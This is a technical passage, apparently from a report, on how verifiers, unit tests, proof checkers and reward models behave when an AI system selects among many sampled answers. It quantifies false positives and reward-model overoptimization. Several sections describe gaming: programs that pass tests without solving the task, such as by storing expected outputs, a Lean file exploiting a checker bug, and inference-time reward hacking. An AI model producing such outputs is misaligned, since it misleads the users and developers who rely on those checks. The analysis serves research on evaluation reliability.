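Let p be the accuracy of a single sample, r the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted candidate is right is

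r × p / (r × p + f × (1 - p))

Suppose a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on the bridge question. Of 1,000 candidates, 300 give the right answer, 1937, and 285 of these pass. So do 70 of the 700 wrong candidates. Therefore 285 of the 355 accepted answers, or about 80%, are right.

Verifiers are more likely to pass a plausible error than an obvious one. If this verifier passed 40% of the 550 candidates that gave the user's false year, 1932, it would accept 220 of them, along with 15 of the 150 scattered errors. Of the 520 accepted answers, 285 (55%) would then be right.

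Drawing more candidates does not improve either figure, because the draws are independent and earlier rejections do not make the next candidate any better. Let s be the probability that a candidate passes, which is the denominator of the formula above. If the system draws candidates until one passes, the chance that it stops at draw k with a right answer is (1 - s)^(k - 1) × r × p. Summing over all k gives r × p / s, the same accuracy as for a single accepted candidate.

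With at most N candidates, the system may also find that nothing passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the probability of returning a right answer as (r × p / s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N). For the two versions of the bridge verifier, the outcomes are as follows:

| How often 1932 passes | Candidates (N) | Returns 1937 | Returns a wrong year | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
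| 10% | 4 | 66.4% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| 10% | 16 | 80.2% | 19.7% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 1 | 28.5% | 23.5% | 48.0% |
| 40% | 4 | 51.9% | 42.8% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 16 | 54.8% | 45.2% | 0.0% |

More candidates mean that the system answers more often, but the wrong answers grow in the same proportion as the right ones.

Both versions still reduce sycophancy. The user's false year, 1932, makes up 15% of accepted answers in the first version and 42% in the second, compared with 55% of single samples. The verifier would increase sycophancy here only if it passed more than two thirds of the samples that answered 1932.

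That can happen on individual questions even if the average rate is only 40%. A verifier that looks only at the year may always accept 1932 or always reject it. A 40% rate would then mean that the false claim always passes on 40% of similar questions and never on the rest. Accepted answers are right 95% of the time on questions where the claim never passes, but only 34% of the time where it always does. In the second case, they repeat the user's claim 65% of the time, ten points more often than single samples do.

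### Proof checkers and mass sampling

A proof checker is a program that takes a proof written in a formal language and tests every step against the rules of logic. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians.

If a checker never accepts an invalid proof, f is zero and every accepted proof is valid, however rarely the model produces one. This makes it worthwhile to draw a very large number of samples. If one attempt in 10,000 yields a valid proof, the chance of producing at least one for the checker to pick out is 63% with 10,000 attempts and 99% with 50,000. A verifier that passed 1% of wrong attempts would be nearly useless here, since it would accept about 100 wrong proofs for each valid one.

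In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) includes both a written proof and a Lean version. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that formal verification took a further 17 hours after the search. This account shows Lean confirming the final result, but does not show that it filtered each agent's attempts during the search. Even so, mathematicians could rely on the formal theorem without trusting the agents or knowing how many of them had failed.

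Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show that the formal statement is the intended one. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, zero is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because a sound checker will reject any proof of a false statement. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, since a large search is likely to find the easy proof and the checker will correctly accept it. Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions.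 According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups.

A Lean file may also prove something other than the result it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena points out that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted over a sign error.

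A valid formal proof also does not show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until the checker accepts it. This does not undermine the formal theorem, but a system that shows a user the written proof with a "checked" label presents unchecked text as verified.

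Finally, the checker may have bugs. In July 2026, a Lean file written with AI assistance appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The file exploited a bug in Lean's checker, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. It also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers released a fix for their bug an hour after receiving the report.

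Mass sampling makes rare bugs more of a concern, because only one false proof among many thousands of attempts has to get past the checker. But Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit its bugs without being asked to. Lean now also includes a checker with a proof of its consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the checking code but not in the compiler that builds it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

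The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how thorough such checking can be. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof within about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 modules, all of which compiled without errors. The proof took a mathematician months of work with Claude, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, so it is not an example of mass sampling.

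### Unit tests and the best number of attempts

Most tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. Instead, programs are usually checked with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used such tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* to demonstrate the limit derived above.

They worked with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and longer versions, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+, determined whether an accepted program was correct. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

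Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the longer ones. For many of these models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single sample from GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in this part of the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

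Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts to allow if a wrong program does harm. They gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. Across the study, it was often below ten, even though the calculation treated attempts as free. For some weaker models, such as Code Llama, the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small.

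For a single question, accuracy stays the same however many candidates the system draws. Over many questions, though, the easy ones pass early, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two types of task, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Their formulas give these results:

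| Attempt that passes | Chance that the task was easy before this attempt | Chance that the accepted program is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |
| Much later | Almost 0% | 37% |

If the harm from accepting a wrong program equals the benefit from accepting a right one, a program is worth accepting only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, so the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, the threshold is 67% and the system should stop after one attempt. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the threshold is 91% and the system should not use this model at all.

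With no limit on attempts, the share of tasks with a correct program rises from 56% to 72%, but the share with a wrong one rises from 11% to 28%. Users who see only the first increase will think extra sampling is a clear improvement.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* later found that a *wrong* program is more likely to pass if it comes from a stronger model. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every correct program passed, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. A strong model's errors are harder to detect, so developers need to measure a verifier's accuracy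 again whenever they change the model.

### Weak tests in coding benchmarks

HumanEval tasks are short and the models in these comparisons are old, but weak tests also affect larger programming tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must write patches (code changes) for 500 real software problems. A patch counts as a solution if it passes tests written by the software's developers.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) summarises the results for 877 patches from three systems. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, not just those in the benchmark, 68 patches (8%) failed. They also generated new tests to compare the patches with the developers' own solutions, and 260 patches (30%) behaved differently. The full set of developers' tests had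 missed 215 of these.

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' solution can still be correct, because that solution may include details that nobody asked for. The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and found 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. If the 77 were typical, between 74 and 246 of the 260 suspicious patches would be wrong. The range is wide because even people with plenty of time find it hard to tell whether a patch is correct.

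*SWE-Proof* (2026) used a more aggressive audit. For each accepted patch, an automated auditor tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the developers' solution would pass. The paper reports that this overturned 26.8% of patches that had passed every original test. The figure appears to be the difference between two pass rates, in which case the share of accepted patches overturned would be higher. Some of the overturned patches may also differ harmlessly from the developers' solution.

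Stronger tests can catch more of these errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in tests. They may never run the code that a patch affects, or they may run it without checking the behaviour that matters. Its method generates tests for the code that was missed, then creates plausible wrong patches that pass the tests and adds new tests to reject them. This lowers f, but no finite set of tests covers every input.

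### Selecting code that passes without solving the task

When tests pass some wrong programs, those programs make up a larger share of returned answers than of single samples. If 20% of a model's programs solve a task, 10% pass the tests without solving it, and 70% fail, the false passes make up 10% of single samples but a third of accepted programs, an increase of 23 percentage points. On a harder task, where 1% of programs solve it and 1% pass falsely, the share of false passes rises from 1% to 50%.

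Selecting only programs that pass divides the rate of each kind of passing program by s, the overall pass rate. The lower s is, the more common a rare trick can become among the selected programs. If a model occasionally stores the expected outputs instead of computing them, sampling until something passes will return such a program most often on tasks the model cannot solve honestly.

Most false passes probably look less deliberate than that. Stroebl and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted number words correctly but dropped duplicates. Programs that passed falsely also followed naming and layout instructions less closely than correct programs did, so a user who relies on the tests may get code that is worse in other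 ways too.

### Searching for sources

For factual questions such as the year of the bridge, a system can search documents and accept a candidate only if a passage supports it. This check can catch an error that only the model makes. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that the user, the model and the documents share. If the user read 1932 on a popular website, the system may find the same page and treat the user's claim as confirmed.

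The source may also describe a different event, such as the start of construction in 1932 or the opening that year of another bridge with the same name. The program that compares the passage with the answer is often a language model, which can also make mistakes. Showing users the source is more helpful than only telling them that the answer was verified, because they can check the source themselves.

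### Trained answer checkers

When no program or source can settle a question, developers may use a language model as the verifier. They can train a model for this purpose or prompt an existing one.

A good checker of this kind can still be useful in difficult mathematics. *Heimdall* (2025) trained a verifier to check solutions to competition problems, and combined its verdicts on solutions that reached the same answer. With few candidates, this method beat majority voting and was nearly as accurate as a perfect selector. The gap to the perfect selector grew with more candidates, until the method scored 83.3% and the perfect selector 93.3%. That difference is only three problems out of 30, but a verifier with false positives should produce a widening gap, because coverage keeps rising while the accuracy of accepted answers does not.

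Judging whole proofs is harder. In a test of proofs written by models, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and 26.7% of invalid ones. At those rates, if 30% of a model's proofs were valid, 56% of the proofs this judge accepted would be valid. If only 5% were valid, the figure would be 13%. Such a judge is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where valid proofs are rarest and people would most like its help.

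The judge rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reason. When the judge also had to locate and explain the error in line with expert annotations, its success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. A system that passed the judge's criticism on to the user would often give a mistaken explanation.

Verifiers can catch more invalid proofs when they check each step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared several ways of checking 21 research-level proofs. When GPT-5.4 judged each proof as a whole, it repeatedly accepted some of the invalid ones. An agent required to check every step and then confirm each suspected flaw caught all ten invalid proofs and approved eight of the 11 valid ones. Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish a low error rate, because a checker that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all ten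 about 6% of the time.

People often argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and *Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematical problems, and they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would have equal shares, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

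Smaller models can also judge reasonably well, but less consistently. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that they were at most about 10% less accurate than leading models but up to about 25% less consistent when judging the same proof again. Better prompts removed much of the difference.

Repeating the check and taking a majority vote can remove random mistakes, but it reinforces mistakes that most judges share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested this with eight language models that judged answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one randomly chosen verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The rate rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so the extra checks did not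 help. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes were less alike, the majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict did. With 64 candidates, the system returned a right answer 4.8 percentage points more often.

Checkers also reject right answers, which matters most when there are few candidates. In the same study, a software agent solved 32.5% of SWE-bench problems with a single attempt. When a model-based verifier had to approve the patch first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the system discarded correct patches and had no others to submit. With more attempts, a strict verifier became worthwhile.

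Some trained verifiers can also pass answers with no real content. Developers need to test for this weakness separately, because an average error rate on ordinary wrong answers will not reveal it. Verifiers that return a continuous score instead of a verdict also have a problem with extreme scores, as do reward models.

### When "accepted" becomes a confident error

A false positive does more harm if the system presents acceptance as proof. A majority vote on the bridge question is usually wrong, but users can see from the low agreement rate that the answer may be wrong. With 16 candidates and a verifier that passes 1932 in 40% of cases, the answer is wrong less often (45% of the time), but every wrong answer is labeled "verified". If users take that to mean certainty, the calibration error is 0.45.

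A more honest system would recalibrate, as with agreement rates, and report how often accepted answers are right. It would also report when no candidate passed, instead of returning a rejected one without comment.

The number of candidates that passed can make the estimate more precise. In the two-type model of programming tasks, an accepted program is right 96% of the time if all eight candidates pass, but 37% of the time if only one does. A system that labels both programs "passed all tests" leaves out information it already has. But a high pass rate is reassuring only if the verifier does not accept the model's mistake. If it always accepted the wrong answer 1932 on the bridge question, about 85% of the candidates would pass, and only a third of those would be right.

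## Overoptimization in reward-model reranking

Reranking with a reward model always selects an answer, because one of the N candidates always has the highest score, whereas a pass-or-fail check can reject them all. Adding candidates can raise the highest score but never lower it. The quality of the selected answer often improves too at first, but overoptimization can reverse the gain as N keeps growing.

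### Learning a score from comparisons

Each comparison used to train a reward model records which of two answers to the same prompt a person, or another model, preferred. A formula turns the two answers' scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that answer A beats answer B. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the standard one, the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, it is

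P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected answers.

Only the difference between scores matters in this formula. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2 does not by itself show that an answer is probably right. Best-of-N needs only the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant does not change which candidate wins.

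The comparisons used to train a reward model mostly cover typical answers, but best-of-N selects answers with unusually high scores. With 64 candidates, the winner scores higher than about 98.5% of single samples on average. Selection therefore depends most on scores in the range where the reward model had the least training data.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of returned answers and single samples. They take the logarithm of how many times more likely each returned answer is under selection than in a single sample, then average over returned answers.

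For best-of-N, the divergence has a simple formula if no two answers tie. Rank all possible answers by score from 0 to 1, so that a single sample is equally likely to land at any rank. The highest of N candidates is then N × u^(N-1) times as likely as a single sample to have rank u. The average of log u over returned answers is -1/N, so the average logarithm of this ratio is

divergence = log N - (N - 1)/N

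This gives 0.64 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Doubling N always adds less than 0.7 nats, so a small increase on this scale can mean many more candidates.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as common as it is in single samples. This limit gives little protection against a fault that is already fairly common. If 2% of samples have a fault that always earns the top score, 28% of best-of-16 answers will have it.

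### The rise and fall of quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed an experiment that several later studies copied. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on about 90,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose among answers from a GPT-3 model, and they checked the gold scores of the chosen answers.

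They fitted the results with a curve in which d is the square root of the divergence and R is the gain in gold score over a single sample:

R(d) = d(a - bd)

The coefficient a gives the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly the proxy's flaws outweigh that improvement. The slope of the curve is a - 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). Quality returns to the level of a single sample at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence at the peak.

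The following table uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.3.

| Candidates (N) | Divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Average answer quality peaks at about 43 candidates but does not fall below that of a single sample until about 180,000. Between those points, a system is overoptimizing but still beats a single sample on average. The curve only describes average quality, so some individual faults may become more common much earlier than 180,000.

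Gao and colleagues chose the formula using batches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fitted when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their scores could be used for more selection before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger answering model started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

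These models date from 2022, so the coefficients are mainly of historical interest. The design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how well the gold model reflects what people want. Using newer models would not remove this limitation.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and chose the best batch size for each proxy, up to 8,192 candidates. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the divergence, whichever is smaller. This means the best divergence grows with log M, so a proxy trained on little data supports only mild selection.

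If the gain were proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter. With noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the experiment gives better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

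### Why the winning score overstates quality

Suppose each score equals true quality plus a random error, and the errors average zero over all answers. The winning score will still be too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to win if its error is positive. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

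If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a formula in Gao and colleagues' paper gives the share of the score gain that is real:

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the error varies as much as true quality does, the share is one half. The table shows the average gains over a single sample in that case, measured in standard deviations of true quality.

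| Candidates (N) | Gain in winning score | Gain in true quality | Gain with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

With 16 candidates, the top-ranked answer scores 2.5 standard deviations above a single sample but is actually only 1.25 better. The actual gain is half the apparent gain for any number of candidates, but the gap between the two more than doubles from 4 candidates to 64.

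A developer could correct the score by halving its distance from the average. The same correction works for any N, because an answer with a given score has the same expected quality whether it came from a batch of 4 or of 64. Halving makes the reported score more accurate but doesn't improve the answer, because the same candidate is still selected. The correction also depends on the formula holding for extreme scores, which are rare in any set of single samples the developer might use to check it.

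Under these assumptions, quality never falls as N grows, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall in their experiment had another cause. They mainly suspect that the proxy misjudges answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which may be true of ordinary answers but not of very long ones.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model can eliminate the gain from selection even if they are unrelated to quality.

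Suppose a reward model scores 99% of answers perfectly. A fault adds a large amount to the scores of the other 1%, whatever their quality, and this amount varies so widely that the candidate with the largest error is always chosen. If none of the N candidates has a faulty score, the system returns the best one. Otherwise, it returns an effectively random answer. The expected gain is therefore 0.99^N times the gain with perfect scores.

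| Candidates (N) | Chance of a faulty score in the batch | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at about 24 candidates and disappears by 1,000. A developer who tested this reward model on single samples would find 99% of its scores exactly right and might not expect this decline.

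The same thing happens without a separate fault if answer quality is normally distributed and the reward model's errors have a heavy enough tail. Extremely good answers are then much rarer than extremely large errors, so a very high score almost always comes from an error and is almost no evidence of quality.

However, scoring errors unrelated to quality cannot make the average returned answer worse than a single sample. For any fixed set of N errors, a second rule could pick each candidate as often as best-of-N does but ignore quality. Both rules would have the same average error, and best-of-N would have at least as high an average score because it always picks the highest-scoring candidate. Its average quality must therefore be at least as high as the second rule's, which is the same as a single sample's because that rule ignores quality. For best-of-N to do worse than a single sample,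 the score must tend to overrate bad answers in particular, as it would if empty padding raised it.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the expected winning score grows no faster than a power of log N if the chance of an extreme score falls at least as fast as a stretched exponential. The paper concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe collapse that can occur when developers train a model against such a score. But the limit applies to the score and does not guarantee that quality also rises.

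*Best-of-Tails* (2026) also identifies rare, extreme scores as a cause of reward hacking. It uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, to describe a bounded score where many answers come close to the maximum.

### When best-of-N is the best possible rule

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how close any selection rule can get to a good target model when the score is imperfect. They assume that the average squared difference between score and true quality is ε² on single samples, but the score may be much less accurate on the answers that selection favours.

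Their result also depends on a *coverage coefficient*, C, which measures how much more often the target model gives its answers than the original model does. This kind of coverage differs from pass@N. If the target always answers the bridge question with 1937, and the original model gives that answer 30% of the time, C is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Let Q be the highest possible quality. Up to a constant factor, the average quality of best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

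Q × C × log(Q/ε) / N + ε√N

once N is large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because selection makes any answer at most N times as common. The average squared error of returned answers is therefore at most Nε², and the average error at most ε√N.

With the best choice of N, the shortfall of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, while that of the best possible rule is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001 before constants. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N's shortfall is this large, so a better proof could not close the gap.

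The gap nearly closes if no answer is much more common in the target than in the original model. This condition is stricter than a low coverage coefficient, because the coefficient is only an average. The two conditions are the same when answers are either right or wrong and the target picks evenly among the right ones, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal on questions like the one about the bridge.

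Sriraman and Block argue that average quality is often the wrong measure, because people usually compare answers rather than assign them true numerical values. They instead use the *win rate*, the chance that the returned answer is better than a fresh single sample, with ties counting as half. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it is wrong about which of two single samples is better.

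Under these assumptions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while Huang and colleagues' more complicated alternative can do much worse. Sriraman and Block say that the two papers, both co-written by Block, do not formally contradict each other. The main point of disagreement is which measure is more realistic.

The choice between win rate and average quality matters most when selection occasionally returns a disastrous answer. Suppose all single samples have the same quality, and selection returns an answer one point better 90% of the time and 20 points worse 10% of the time. The win rate is 90%, but average quality falls by 1.1 points. A system that occasionally asserts something false and harmful could therefore still have an excellent win rate. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two measures always agree, because the win rate is 50% plus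 half the gain in accuracy.

Both papers find that best-of-N becomes vulnerable to reward hacking when N is too large. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the loss from reward hacking is proportional to N × e × log(1/e), where e is the rate of pairwise disagreement. If the reward model gets 5% of pairs wrong, this term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss in win rate, once there are seven or more candidates (ignoring the constant factor). The bound therefore supports best-of-N in principle but is too loose for a developer to use in choosing N.

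### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues rank answers by score and ask how the answers' true quality varies with rank, without assuming anything about the size of the reward model's average error. According to their theorem, average quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. That leaves four patterns: quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout.

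The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of answers are wrong, the next 45% are right, the next 4.99% are wrong, and the top 0.01% are right. A single sample is then right 45% of the time, best-of-4 is right 75% of the time, best-of-64 only 4%, and best-of-100,000 almost always. Accuracy rises, falls, and rises again, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

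This affects the tuning method HedgeTune, which searches for the selection strength at which a slight increase would neither raise nor lower quality. If there are several such points, it may return the wrong one. HedgeTune also needs true quality scores for a calibration set. These might come from a stronger but more expensive judge, in which case the judge's accuracy limits how good the result can be.

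### Smaller batches and softer selection

The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller N. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a small reward model called OASST to select among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Stopping at the peak would have avoided both losses, but the researchers identified the peak from the test answers. A developer would have to estimate it from other questions.

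With a better reward model, best-of-N can still improve accuracy when choosing among far more candidates. With 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N was still more accurate than a single sample in 10 of 12 combinations of reward model and test. The two exceptions both involved OASST, the smallest of the four reward models.

*Soft best-of-N* keeps the batch size but chooses less strictly, returning candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its reward-model score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, which is equivalent to drawing a single sample, and when λ is very large the top candidate is almost always returned. A candidate that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be returned at λ = 1 and 148 times as likely at λ = 5.

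Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the score equal to true quality except for the 5% of answers with the highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. With about 50 or more candidates, the best λ raised expected quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-N. They built in the flaw and tuned λ on true quality, so a 10% gain is possible but developers should not expect it. In a more realistic test with trained reward models, soft selection also kept quality at its peak. Where the reward model's scores always conflicted with true quality, the best setting was λ = 0.

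Sriraman and Block propose another way to select less strictly, by returning a random candidate from the top 1/M of the batch. With N = 64 and M = 16, this means choosing at random among the top four. Increasing N while keeping M fixed locates the top sixteenth more precisely without making selection stricter. In the example with 1% faulty scores, the gain would approach about 1.7 as N grew, because about five in six of the candidates in the top sixteenth have sound scores. Ordinary best-of-N gains at most 1.5 in that example. The developer still has to choose M, and too large a value brings back overoptimization.

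Huang and colleagues' alternative ignores candidates below a certain score, gives the rest weights that rise steadily with their scores, and draws one at random according to those weights. On GSM8K, with OASST as the reward model and 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while their method left it about the same (+0.9%). With the two largest reward models, the methods performed about equally well on GSM8K. The comparison favours the new method because Huang and colleagues tuned its setting but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

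### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. If four models have independent normal errors, each with the same variance as the candidates' quality, averaging cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single model's. The share of the score gain that reflects better quality rises from 50% to 80%, and the gain in quality at N = 16 rises from 1.25 to 1.58 standard deviations.

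That calculation is a best case, because reward models trained on similar data probably share many errors. Averaging does not remove an error that all four models share, just as voting does not remove a mistake that most samples share. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization, but according to the title of one, ensembles do not eliminate it.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

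Yu and colleagues reduce the scores of unusual answers, on the grounds that a reward model is least reliable there. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those in its training data, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = reward score - λ × prediction error

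Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained the network only on Llama-3.2-3B's answers to GSM8K training questions, without checking whether those answers were right. They then applied it to GSM8K test questions and to two other benchmarks.

| Test and selection rule | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K, penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
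| GSM8K, both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500, reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500, penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500, both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard, penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

At N = 512, adding the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on MATH-500 and 9.3 on BigBench-Hard. The 15.5% gain that Yu and colleagues report on GSM8K is a relative increase, from the reward model's accuracy at N = 512 to the combined method's best accuracy. They describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with N, although it ended 1.5 points below its peak.

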